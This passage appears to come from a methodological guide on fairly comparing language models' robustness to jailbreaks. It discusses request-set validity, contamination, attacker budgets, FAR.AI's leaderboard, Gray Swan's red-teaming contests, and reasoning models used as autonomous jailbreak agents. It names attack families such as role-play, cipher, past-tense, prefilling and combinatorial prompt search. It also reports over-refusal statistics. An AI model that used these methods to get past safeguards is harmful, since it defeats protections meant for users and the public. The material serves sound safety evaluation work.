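Training with reasoning lowered every rate, which gives some support to OpenAI's claim, at least for small open models. The protection was incomplete, as shown by the persuasion results and by an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, which breached the 8B reasoning model 68% of the time. Wang and colleagues studied those breaches and added a guideline about invented roles and scenarios, after which the rate fell to 14%. Only the 68% is a result for an unfamiliar attack, because the researchers wrote the guideline in response to that attack.

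Results from other experiments differ on how much it matters to leave attack families out of training. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) used plain harmful requests to train reasoning models to refuse, then tested them on WildJailbreak, which has nearly 5,000 attack tactics. The models were less robust there than on a few well-known attacks, and training on more safety examples gave a similar breach rate. The paper concludes that safety training needs to include attacks.

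*AttentionSwitch* (November 2026), by contrast, found that omitting attack families from training barely changed the average rejection rate. Its defence selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which parts of the text the model draws on. The defended model rejected 96.58% of attacks on average when the training examples included plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and computer-optimised strings, and 96.44% when they included only plain requests. Over-refusal stayed near 10%. The difference was small possibly because the defence strengthens refusals that a model has already learned from its developer, in which case the omitted families would have been new to the defence but not necessarily to the model. The averages could also hide a large drop on one family.

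An older experiment, in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024), left out one attack at a time, but it trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input. The probes were trained on nine attacks to predict whether a jailbreak prompt would succeed, then tested on the tenth. Mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than random guessing.

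### Measuring distance from known attacks

A tester might prefer to replace these judgements with a number by calculating how far an attack lies from known ones, either in its text or in the model's internal activity. Wang and colleagues borrow a formula from research on models that face data unlike their training data. In its informal version:

ε_test ≤ ε_train + d + λ

Here ε_test is the breach rate on the new attacks, ε_train is the rate on requests like those in training, d is the distance between the two groups as the model represents them, and λ is an error that training cannot remove. The formula sets only an upper limit on ε_test, so a large distance allows a high breach rate but does not guarantee one.

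Someone outside the company can't calculate d properly because it requires the training data. Public attacks can stand in for that data, but the result depends on which features the tester measures. Zhang and colleagues found that fixed measures fail on harmless prompts that contain alarming words. On Qwen3-14B, Sorokoletova and colleagues used the model's attention patterns to tell verse from prose almost perfectly, but those patterns were much worse at predicting which replies would be unsafe.

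Measuring an attack's novelty by the model's internal activity can also be circular. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) found that the stronger a jailbreak was, the more the model processed it like a safe prompt. Similarly, in Wang and colleagues' refusal-trained model, unfamiliar attacks overlapped with harmless requests and were separate from plain harmful ones. An attack may therefore look far from known harmful requests because it works. A tester who selected "novel" attacks by this distance would find that they succeed because the method selects successful attacks.

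### Separating novelty from strength

Even an attack that is certainly new to a model may succeed mainly because it is strong enough to work even if the developer had trained against it. Bisconti and colleagues touch on this when they compare verse with the established jailbreak techniques in the MLCommons benchmark. Those techniques raised the breach rate from 20% to 40%, while verse raised it from 8% to 43%. But MLCommons used its own judge, and Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that its labels may not be equivalent to theirs.

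A better control is a familiar attack of the same strength. The tester needs a reference model that has had no training against either attack, such as an open model trained only on plain refusals, and picks a familiar and a new attack that breach it equally often. Suppose both succeed on 50% of requests to the reference model and then give these results on the bank's two candidates:

| Attack | Reference model | Finch | Heron |
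|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| New | 50% | 30% | 22% |

Finch's resistance seems to depend heavily on training on the attack, while Heron's carries over almost completely to the new one. Testing only the familiar attack would favour Finch, and testing only the new one would favour Heron without showing why.

Wang and colleagues' figures allow a rough version of this control, although they did not set out to run it. On their 8B refusal-trained model, the role-play, cipher and past-tense attacks had similar breach rates, at 45.5%, 58% and 50%. They also tested Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had safety-trained itself. There the role-play prompts succeeded on 2% of requests, the cipher attack on none and the past-tense attack on 21%. The first two attacks were circulating in 2023, while researchers published the past-tense attack in July 2024, three months after Meta released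 the model. We would expect this pattern if Meta's training had covered the older attacks and missed the newer one, although only Meta could confirm that. The comparison is also inexact because the refusal-trained model came from a slightly later Llama version.

The choice of reference model affects the match. On the 70B refusal-trained model, the past-tense attack was the weakest of the three, at 40% against 70% and 94.5%. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* compared 33 attacks across 20 open models and found that whether an attack on one model also worked on another depended on how strong it was on the original model and how similarly the two models represent harmless prompts. An attack's strength on a reference model is therefore a reasonable guide to its strength on other models, but a better one when the models are alike. A tester comparing two very different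 models should match the attacks on several reference models and check that the conclusion holds for each.

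## Choosing the harmful requests

After matching attacks for strength, the tester still has to choose which harmful requests they will disguise. This choice can change the breach rate even when the model and the attack stay the same. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured this effect on 13 open models. They took five public safety tests, all based on major AI companies' usage policies, and combined each test's requests with each test's scoring method. The standard deviation in a model's rate of unsafe replies was typically about 10 percentage points when only the requests changed, and about 16 points when only the scoring method changed.

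The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks across these combinations, but the models in the middle changed places. One model, which its developer had adapted for finance, varied by nine places. A tester comparing two models of similar safety could therefore find either one safer, depending on the requests and the scoring.

### An audit of 160 requests

A request set has content validity if its items represent what the test is supposed to cover. In a breach-rate test, this means that complying with any request in the set violates the policy.

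Chu and colleagues compared 17 attacks using 160 requests that seemed to meet this standard. They merged the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft into 16 categories and wrote ten requests for each, and two people checked that every request violated the policy for its category. But even with no attack, the breach rate ranged from 0.31 on Llama 2 7B to 0.52 on Vicuna 7B, and it reached 0.94 in some categories.

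Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found some that were clearly not harmful. For example, the adult-content category included questions about how to use adult dating apps and how subscription sites charge, which the companies' policies do not forbid on any reasonable reading.

They also judged all ten requests in the political category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. It prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign material aimed at particular demographic groups. They found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two harmless requests. Many requests were questions about whether the model could do something forbidden, and lacked the detail it would need to do it. One was about campaign materials for different demographic groups but didn't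 mention politics. Meta's Llama 3 treated it as a marketing question and replied with a request for more information.

Only one of the ten requests was a clear violation, a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-written messages, and Llama 3 refused it. A model that refused only this request and answered the other nine could have a breach rate of 90% in the category without any clear violation. Chu and colleagues had reported that one attack breached GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more than 80% of the time in this category, despite OpenAI's ban. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading.

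The audit used one company's policy, while the request set drew on five, and it went through only one category item by item. It therefore doesn't show how many of the 160 requests are invalid. Even a moderate number would distort a comparison, because the more helpful model would be marked as breached for answering harmless requests. If 40 of the 160 were harmless, a model that answered those 40 and refused the rest would have a breach rate of 25% without giving any harmful help.

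### Writing and checking the requests

The tester should start by writing down the policy, so that there is a rule to check each request against. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), only 38% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed explicitly based their definitions or measures on an established framework, regulation or societal standard. *AILuminate* (2025), which describes the MLCommons benchmark, provides an example of a usable policy that separates acceptable replies from unacceptable ones for each type of harm. For example, a reply may describe violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it.

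The harmful requests should cover every part of the policy. MLCommons hired three suppliers to write prompts for 12 categories of harm. Half of the prompts are written as if by people who ask outright, and half as if by people who know a little about safeguards and might, for instance, claim to be safety researchers. Only the first half would make good base requests for a breach-rate test, because a false claim like that is already a mild attack.

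People who know the subject should then check that complying with each request would be a real violation. A layperson may not notice that a frightening chemistry question makes no scientific sense or that the answer is in any textbook.

The tester also has to decide how many requests to include from each domain and level of severity. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the results of 81 models on HarmBench, a widely used set of 400 requests. About half are direct harmful requests, a quarter place the request in a longer scenario, and a quarter ask for copyrighted text. A statistical model that gave each AI model a separate refusal ability for each type predicted unseen results much better than one that gave it a single ability. HarmBench's overall score therefore combines different abilities, and a quarter of it would depend on copyright requests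 even if the tester were a bank worried about fraud.

Using the same number of requests in each domain does not make the domains equally difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a test may be like a beginner's exam in one domain and a graduate exam in another. If a model is breached more often on fraud than on hate speech, the reason may be that the fraud requests were milder.

Near-duplicate requests give a topic unintended extra weight. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, compared the wording of the 520 requests in AdvBench, another widely used set, and found that more than 45% were nearly identical to at least one other. Chu and colleagues counted 24 requests about bombs in the same set. Duplicates also make the sample look larger than it is, because a model that answers one version will probably answer the others.

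Each harmful request should be paired with a harmless one on the same subject. If a model refuses both, it may be reacting to the subject rather than the harm. *AgentHarm* (2024), a test of models that use tools to carry out tasks, pairs a request to order a forged passport with a request to report a lost passport to a consulate. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) pairs harmful and harmless requests about national security that share keywords or topics.

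A breach rate can't replace this check. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance across 21 models (r = −0.032). A tester can't rely on the harmless requests alone either. *PsychoSafe* (2026) reports on a model trained to refuse in a more psychologically informed way. That model refused only 3.6% of harmless requests, fewer than the original model, but it also refused just 17% of similarly worded harmful requests, compared with 59% for the original.

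### How FAR.AI built its set

FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, uses 360 harmful requests, called attacker goals, divided equally among five domains: chemical; biological; radiological and nuclear; explosives; and cyber (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Half of each domain's requests come from a technical set called DeepHarm and half from a plainer one called Propensity.

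For DeepHarm, the team divided each domain into six subtopics and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model whose safeguards they had bypassed, to draft 15 requests for each subtopic. The same model then revised the drafts to remove stated motives and anything that suggested a legitimate use. Three other models rated the results, and people reviewed the requests whose ratings differed. The team kept a total of 180 requests, six per subtopic.

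Two outside experts then rated each request on whether it made technical sense, whether it was more harmful than ordinary dual-use information, which has both legitimate and harmful uses, and whether someone could make it sound innocent without changing what it asked for. The last criterion excludes requests that are harmful only because of a stated motive. For example, a question about buying flour for forbidden pancakes becomes an ordinary question about buying flour if the asker leaves out the pancakes. FAR.AI revised any request that failed at least one criterion.

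Propensity contains 180 requests whose harmful purpose is obvious. The team selected some from an earlier collection, had DeepSeek-V4-Pro write others, and used two models to remove duplicates and unworkable requests. No outside experts rated this set. Combining the two sets makes FAR.AI's 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak harder to reach, because an attack that works on only one of them can succeed on at most half of a domain's requests.

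FAR.AI also sent every plain request ten times to each of four leading models. Grok 4.5 complied at least once with 15 of the 360 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. These rates are far below those for the 160-request set, although the models are also much newer.

In a separate check, the four models classified nearly every request as harmful. However, FAR.AI counted a blocked query as a "harmful" rating, and Anthropic's systems had blocked all the plain requests to Claude Fable 5 before the model could reply. Claude's perfect score may therefore be weak evidence of how the model itself would classify the requests.

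The technical requests on chemistry and explosives are probably the weakest part of the set, because the experts partly disagreed about whether these requests were workable and clearly harmful. Timm and colleagues argue that the models' refusals and the 75% bar limit the problem. The bar does help, since a few doubtful requests can't determine whether an attack counts as universal. The refusals are weaker evidence, because models also refuse harmless questions. Testing the models on harmless chemistry questions at the same technical level would help to show whether they refused these requests because they were harmful or because they were about technical chemistry.

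### When requests leak into training

A public request set loses value when developers train on it, because a model can learn to refuse those particular requests without becoming safer on similar ones. This often happens by accident. The *PsychoSafe* team found 37 of the 440 base requests from a public test, SORRY-Bench, in its own training data, because both collections drew on the same public sources, and excluded them before testing. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, reports that the training data contained another benchmark's test questions, which the team noticed only when it checked where its data came from.

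Both teams could search their own data, which an outside tester can't do with a commercial model. But an exact-match search will miss a paraphrase, so a search that finds nothing doesn't rule out contamination. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a result that depends on the search method and the tester's access.

Outsiders can instead keep some requests private and compare breach rates on the two portions. Suppose the bank publishes 200 of its requests, keeps another 200 private, and gets these results from later versions of its two models:

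| Requests | Finch | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 4% | 9% |
| Private | 16% | 10% |

Finch looks safer than Heron on the public requests but less safe on the private ones. Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between Finch's public and private results, so its developer has probably trained on the public set, and the bank should use the private results.

This reasoning works only if the two portions are equally difficult. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested models that screen requests for harm. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, was 91.0% accurate on published prompts but 33.8% accurate on new ones. Young suggests leakage may be responsible, but many of the new prompts also set the request in a business or research context, which could have made them harder to recognise as harmful. MLCommons avoids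 this problem by drawing its practice set and confidential official set at random from the same pool.

*First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety test, tried the method directly. Its researchers gave one model the public cases with the experts' recommendations and trained another on them. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases and clearly worse on the private ones. Without leakage, the two scores should agree. They did in *GIM* (2026), a test of general abilities, where public and private scores correlated at about 0.97 across 47 model configurations.

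Private requests stay private only if the tester controls where they are sent. *AgentHarm* kept 30% of its tasks private and ran them on a deployment that did not share inputs with the models' developers. Requests, like attacks, stop being secret once they are sent to a developer's own service, so the tester should replace the requests before the next round.

### Fixing the requests before testing

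Trying requests on one model first and keeping those that give interesting results can skew the comparison. Suppose two models, Finch and Heron, are each breached on 20 of 100 requests, with five in common. If the tester keeps only the 20 that breached Finch, Finch's breach rate becomes 100% and Heron's 25%, although both rates were 20% on the full set.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found a similar effect in tests of language understanding. It used one model to filter the test questions and then ranked other models on the rest. The ranking depended on which model did the filtering, and the questions could be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as that model. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) treats this as part of a wider problem, in which the items a dataset leaves out can change a comparison.

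The tester should fix the list of harmful requests before running any of the models. If a reviewer later finds an invalid request, the tester can drop it for every model and report the results with and without it. Keeping only the requests that a model refuses without an attack is also a form of selection, and is a particular problem when one model had much less safety training than the other.

### Adjusting for mild and severe requests

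Even a fixed list of valid requests can favour one model because of its mix of mild and severe harms. Suppose fraud investigators label the bank's requests as mild or severe before testing. A mild request might ask for a misleading sales email, and a severe one for a plan to empty pensioners' accounts. Two testers then use the same attack and scoring but different mixes of 200 requests.

| Requests | Finch | Heron |
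|---|---|---|
| Mild only | 40% | 20% |
| Severe only | 5% | 15% |
| First tester: 160 mild, 40 severe | 33% | 19% |
| Second tester: 40 mild, 160 severe | 12% | 16% |

The first tester would call Heron safer and the second would call Finch safer, although each model behaved identically in both tests. Comparing results from different tests is even riskier because the requests differ as well as the models, as with Finch's 12% from the second test and Heron's 19% from the first.

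The remedy is to calculate a separate rate for each group, or stratum, and combine the rates using the same weights for both models:

Reweighted rate = (share of mild × rate on mild) + (share of severe × rate on severe)

With equal shares, Finch's rate is 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%, and Heron's is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 15% = 17.5%. Heron is now breached less often, but the two models tie when a third of the requests are mild, and Finch is breached less often when fewer are.

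The weights should come from the claim the tester wrote down at the start. If the bank wants to know how often its chatbot will help with fraud, it should weight requests by how often it expects customers to make them. If it cares mainly about serious fraud, it should give severe requests more weight or compare the models on those alone. Publishing the breach rate for each stratum lets readers with other priorities apply their own weights.

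Reweighting corrects only for differences that the tester has recorded. If one test's severe requests were also longer or more technical, adjusting for severity would leave that difference in place. Reweighting also can't make up for a type of request that a test lacks, and the result is unstable when a type has very few requests. If ten severe requests carried half the weight, one extra breach among them would raise the overall rate by five percentage points.

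## Giving every model an equally strong attacker

After choosing the requests, the tester has to decide how to attack each model. The same attack can be much stronger against one model than against another, so using identical attacks can make the comparison unfair. An attacker who adapts to each model avoids that problem, but may put more effort into one model than another.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

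A static attack follows a plan the tester set in advance, while an adaptive attack changes in response to what the target does. Timm and colleagues, who used only static attacks for FAR.AI's leaderboard, classify an attack as adaptive if it queries the target repeatedly to find wording that works. They count it as static to have a second model rewrite a request once, or to send a follow-up message that the tester wrote beforehand.

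Static attacks are cheap to run and easy to repeat. But someone had to develop them, often by trying drafts on a particular model. Suppose a tester spends a week refining ten prompts on Finch, one of the bank's two candidates, and a second week refining ten others on Heron. The tester then sends all 20 prompts to both models:

| Prompts developed on | Breach rate on Finch | Breach rate on Heron |
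|---|---|---|
| Finch | 60% | 20% |
| Heron | 25% | 55% |

The first ten prompts alone would make Heron look far safer, and the second ten would make Finch look safer. Across all twenty, the two models seem about equally vulnerable. Developing every attack on a third model would take less work, but the attacks might work better on whichever of the two resembles it more.

Static sets also become outdated. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December that includes a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. Developers may already have trained their models against such techniques.

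An adaptive attacker reads each reply and changes the next attempt, as a determined person would. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that adaptive attacks overcame most of the defences they tried, including some that seemed almost unbreakable in static tests. But effort is hard to keep equal across models. Someone who breaches Finch in ten minutes may stop, then spend two days on Heron or give up on it after an hour. The tester therefore has to set a budget and a stopping rule for each model before the attacker begins.

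### What to hold equal

There are several ways to measure the attacker's budget, and each leaves something unequal.

| Held equal | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Attempts | The work in each attempt, which may be one line or a 20-message conversation |
| Tokens (the chunks of text that models process) | The number of attempts, since a model that writes long replies uses up the budget sooner |
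| Money | The developer's prices, which need not reflect its safeguards |
| Time | The speed of the model's replies, and so the number of attempts per hour |
| Expertise | The attacker's familiarity with each developer's models |
| Access | The time and money an attacker spends, and whether the test matches what each product really allows |

Access is the hardest thing to equalise. A company that hosts its own model can put filters around it, while anyone can download an open-weight model and directly control how it generates text. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested an attack that writes the beginning of the model's answer, which a company hosting its own model can block. If the tester bans this attack for every model to keep access equal, the comparison will miss a weakness in the models that allow it. Equal access suits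 a comparison of the models' safety training, but a comparison of products should give the attacker whatever access each product permits.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. He also reported that jailbreaks for biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. With a one-hour limit, the institute would have missed the biological misuse jailbreaks while still finding the others.

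A tester should give each model's attacker the same amount of whatever resource the attacker in the claim is short of, and record how much of the other resources each attack uses. The amateurs in the bank's claim are short of attempts, so the tester should allow the same number of attempts on every model. For a government worried about a well-funded group, it would be better to allow the same number of hours of expert work.

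### Plotting the breach rate against the budget

Any single budget is somewhat arbitrary, so the tester should report the breach rate at several budgets, as a curve. Suppose the bank hires experts to attack both models and records the share of requests breached so far:

| Hours of expert work | Finch | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain requests only) | 1% | 3% |
| 1 | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 17% | 20% |
| 10 | 34% | 23% |
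| 40 | 68% | 27% |

Heron looks nearly three times as vulnerable as Finch after one hour, but by 40 hours Finch looks two and a half times as vulnerable as Heron. The curves cross somewhere between five and ten hours. This could happen if Finch's developer had trained it thoroughly against well-known attacks. That training would stop hurried attempts, but an expert with enough time could work out a new method and use it on most requests. Heron's breaches might again come mostly from a small group of requests.

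A tester who stopped at five hours would have ranked the models correctly for a casual attacker but in the wrong order for a patient one. The test report should therefore give the budget at which the ranking reverses and state which budget the original claim was about.

One expert's campaign produces only one of many possible curves, and a lucky idea in the second hour could change its whole shape, so several experts should attack each model. Half of them should start with Finch and half with Heron, because experts will use what they learn from the first model when they attack the second.

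### Extending the curve beyond the test

Real attackers may make far more attempts than a tester can make. The beta-distribution method that Feng and colleagues used, described earlier, extends the curve for repeated attempts at the same requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) addresses the related problem of different prompts, where a model may give no harmful replies to a thousand in testing and still give some when the public sends it millions.

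Their method estimates the probability that each test prompt will produce the harmful behaviour, even when that probability is too small for the behaviour to appear in an ordinary test. The prompts with the highest probabilities matter most, and a larger set of prompts will usually contain one with a higher probability. Jones and colleagues found that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of prompts.

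Suppose the most dangerous of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of causing a breach, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a chance of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, giving chances of roughly 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A test with 1,000 prompts would probably have recorded no breaches.

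Jones and colleagues made successful forecasts for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. To compare two models, the tester would fit each one separately and use forecasts for the same number of prompts, since one model's risk may grow faster than the other's. The forecasts depend on future prompts being similar in kind to the test prompts. A forecast from static prompts may therefore be far too low for an adaptive attacker, who deliberately moves away from prompts that fail.

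### How FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks

FAR.AI's leaderboard applies the static approach to four commercial models. Timm and colleagues began with 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly from research papers, public code and online communities. Of these, 23 are core strategies that carry the harmful request, for example inside a role-play. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a false claim of authority. A further 17 transform the text, for example by encoding it, and the remaining 6 are fixed follow-up messages. The team adapted published prompts instead of copying them because developers tend to block the exact versions that circulate widely. Most of the resulting attacks are therefore new wordings and combinations of known techniques rather than new families.

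An attack consists of one core strategy and any valid selection of additions, with at most one transformation and one follow-up. That allows more than 100 million combinations. The team chose 1,000 at random, spread evenly across the core strategies. One experienced red-teamer put together 500 more, also spread evenly, using additions that tend to work in practice.

Running all 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests for four models would have taken more than two million prompts, so the team used a three-stage funnel. They judged each attack separately for every model and domain.

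| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 |

An attack that passed the third stage's 75% bar counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain. The first stage is short but rejects few strong attacks. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of failing on five or more of the first eight. An attack that works on 30% has about a 19% chance of passing, but the later stages can remove it.

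These were the results in July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The size of the gap between Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro depends on the attacker. Random attacks were 3.5 times as likely to be universal on Grok 4.5 as on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but expert-guided attacks were only 1.7 times as likely (77% against 46%). The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that the random search had also found. The success rates of the two approaches were strongly correlated across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains (a rank correlation of 0.93).

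Timm and colleagues did not tune the expert's attacks to any model. But an expert's sense of what works comes from experience with particular models, so the attacks may work best on those models. The random search did not rely on such judgement and produced the same ranking, which makes the ranking more convincing.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are strong evidence that these models resist this kind of attack better than the other two, but they don't rule out working combinations. When 1,000 random draws produce no successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true share is about 0.3%, or up to 300,000 jailbreaks in a space of 100 million combinations.

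### Putting a price on a jailbreak

The $58 and $278 are averages, the amount FAR.AI spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. That implies it spent about $3,700 on Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A real attacker may need only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what it would take to find the first. Their imagined attacker tries the candidates in random order, each on eight requests. If at least four work, the attacker tests the candidate on a larger sample, 103 requests in all, and stops at the first candidate that passes. By a standard sample-size calculation, 103 requests are enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

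In simplified notation, the expected cost is:

Cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N ÷ W) × R

Here c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of candidates that pass the first check, N is the number of candidates and W is the number expected to pass both checks. R is a correction for redundant attacks. Suppose an attempt costs 2 cents and 10% of candidates pass the first check. The attacker then averages 17.5 attempts per candidate, which cost 35 cents. If 20 of 1,000 candidates would pass both checks, the attacker goes through about 50 before finding one, at a cost of $17.50. Multiplying by R = 4 raises the estimate to $70.

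R is larger when the successful attacks are variations on one idea. To measure the overlap between two attacks, Timm and colleagues divide the number of building blocks they share by the number that appear in either, ignoring blocks that every candidate contains. Two attacks with four blocks each and three in common have an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6. If ten equally successful attacks all overlap with one another by 0.6, they count as 10² ÷ (10 + 90 × 0.6), or about 1.6, distinct attacks. R is 10 divided by the unrounded number, which is 6.4. If the ten attacks had no overlap, R would be 1.

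This correction makes sense when measuring how exposed a model is, because one fix by the developer might stop all ten variations. It is less suitable for calculating an expected price, because someone drawing candidates at random from a pool of 1,000 is just as likely to hit one of ten near-duplicates as one of ten unrelated attacks, and either would work.

The ranking of models by jailbreak cost is much more reliable than the dollar amounts, which vary widely with the method. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a simple average of $24 for cyber requests to Grok 4.5. The corrected estimate is $206, or $954 for an attacker who skips the first check and runs every candidate on the full sample. But Grok 4.5 remained the cheapest model to jailbreak, and Gemini 3.1 Pro the second cheapest, under every setting that Timm and colleagues tried.

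The developer's prices also affect the result, through c. If Google doubled what it charges for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model would appear twice as hard to jailbreak without any change to its safeguards. FAR.AI's average cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro is 4.8 times the cost for Grok 4.5, but random search found only 3.5 times as many jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. The rest of the difference is because FAR.AI spent more on testing Gemini.

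Where the search found no universal jailbreaks for a model, W would be zero and the cost infinite. Timm and colleagues instead set W to about 3, the largest number of successes that is still plausible after finding none, which gives the lower bound of about $14,200. They give the same bound for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, where random search found nothing. The bound is also the same with and without the first check. The formula would normally give a different figure in each case, so $14,200 is better read as a rough limit on what the search could detect than as the price of breaching any particular model. The bound also applies only to the average cost. If the true average were exactly $14,200, about four attackers in ten would succeed for less than half that.

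FAR.AI's announcement overstates one result by describing $58 as enough to develop an attack that works in every domain tested. The technical report counts any attack that meets the success threshold in at least one domain, and no attack met it against Grok 4.5 in biology.

### What the leaderboard leaves out

FAR.AI left adaptive attacks for a later version because running them against each model would have cost much more. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test. Timm and colleagues note that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are both models of this kind, so the leaderboard can't show which is safer or how long either would last against a skilled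 person.

The prices also depend on FAR.AI's toolkit. They cover sending prompts, but not collecting and programming the 67 building blocks or automatically checking whether each reply was a success. They also leave out the risk of losing an account, as some of GAO's investigators did. An amateur without the toolkit might spend time worth much more than $58, while an expert with a good idea might spend less.

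FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as developers release new models. In November it tested Kimi K3.1 Pro separately, so the results don't belong in the same ranking. OpenAI and Google released newer models that month, and the July figures should not be applied to them.

### People competing for prizes

Human attackers can invent methods that no toolkit contains. Gray Swan, an AI security company, recruits them through public competitions called the Arena. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the relaunched Arena offers $300,000 in prize money.

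Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the results of the competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 157,308 of these attempts, or 2.8%, broke the model. Of the 24 ranked models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest, with 11.4%.

Gray Swan tests the models anonymously, so participants can't look up a published attack for a particular model or avoid one known to be hard to break. But the attackers are still unequal. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The results therefore depend heavily on which models this skilled minority spent its time attacking.

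Suppose that Finch and Heron are equally safe: experts break either model with 10% of their messages, and novices with 1%. If experts send 10% of the messages that Finch receives and 50% of those that Heron receives, Finch's breach rate will be 1.9% and Heron's 5.5%. Prize rules could easily produce such a difference in the share of expert messages. A prize for the most breaks would draw experts to models that seem easy to break, and a prize for the first break of each model would draw them to models that no one has broken yet.

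The average model in the November competition received about 220,000 messages, which leaves little room for random error, but some models may still have faced stronger attackers than others. The 38-fold gap between the top and bottom models probably reflects a real difference in safeguards, since it would take a very lopsided mix of attackers to create it. A small gap between models ranked next to each other is much weaker evidence. An organiser could make the comparison fairer by assigning participants to models at random, or by comparing two models only on the results of people who attacked both.

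Gray Swan counts each user message as an attempt, so a break at the end of a 20-message conversation gives the same 5% rate as a one-message attack that works once in 20 tries. The repeated-attempts formula also doesn't apply to messages within one conversation, because they are not independent.

Gray Swan also reuses attacks from the competitions in its other tests. When a tester replays a participant's successful attack on a newer model, the attack is static, whereas the participant who developed it was adjusting to the older model's replies. A lower breach rate for the newer model may therefore partly reflect a weaker attacker.

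### Using AI models as attackers

An AI attacker can adapt to every target without tiring, and the tester can give it the same instructions each time. But the results depend heavily on which attacker the tester chooses. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, had four reasoning models hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets to try to get help with 70 harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests for which each attacker got the most harmful grade of reply from at least one target.

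| Attacker | Requests |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% |

A tester who used only Qwen3 235B as the attacker would have concluded that all nine targets were fairly safe. Qwen3 235B often failed because it revealed its strategy to the target, or because it confused its role and began trying to prevent a jailbreak. The other attackers had the same ten turns but differed in persistence. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped seeking harmful details after one success, while Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more. These models date from 2025, and newer attackers may behave differently.

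The attacker's ability relative to the target also matters. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues tested more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. They used these results to predict attack success from the gap between the two models' capabilities.

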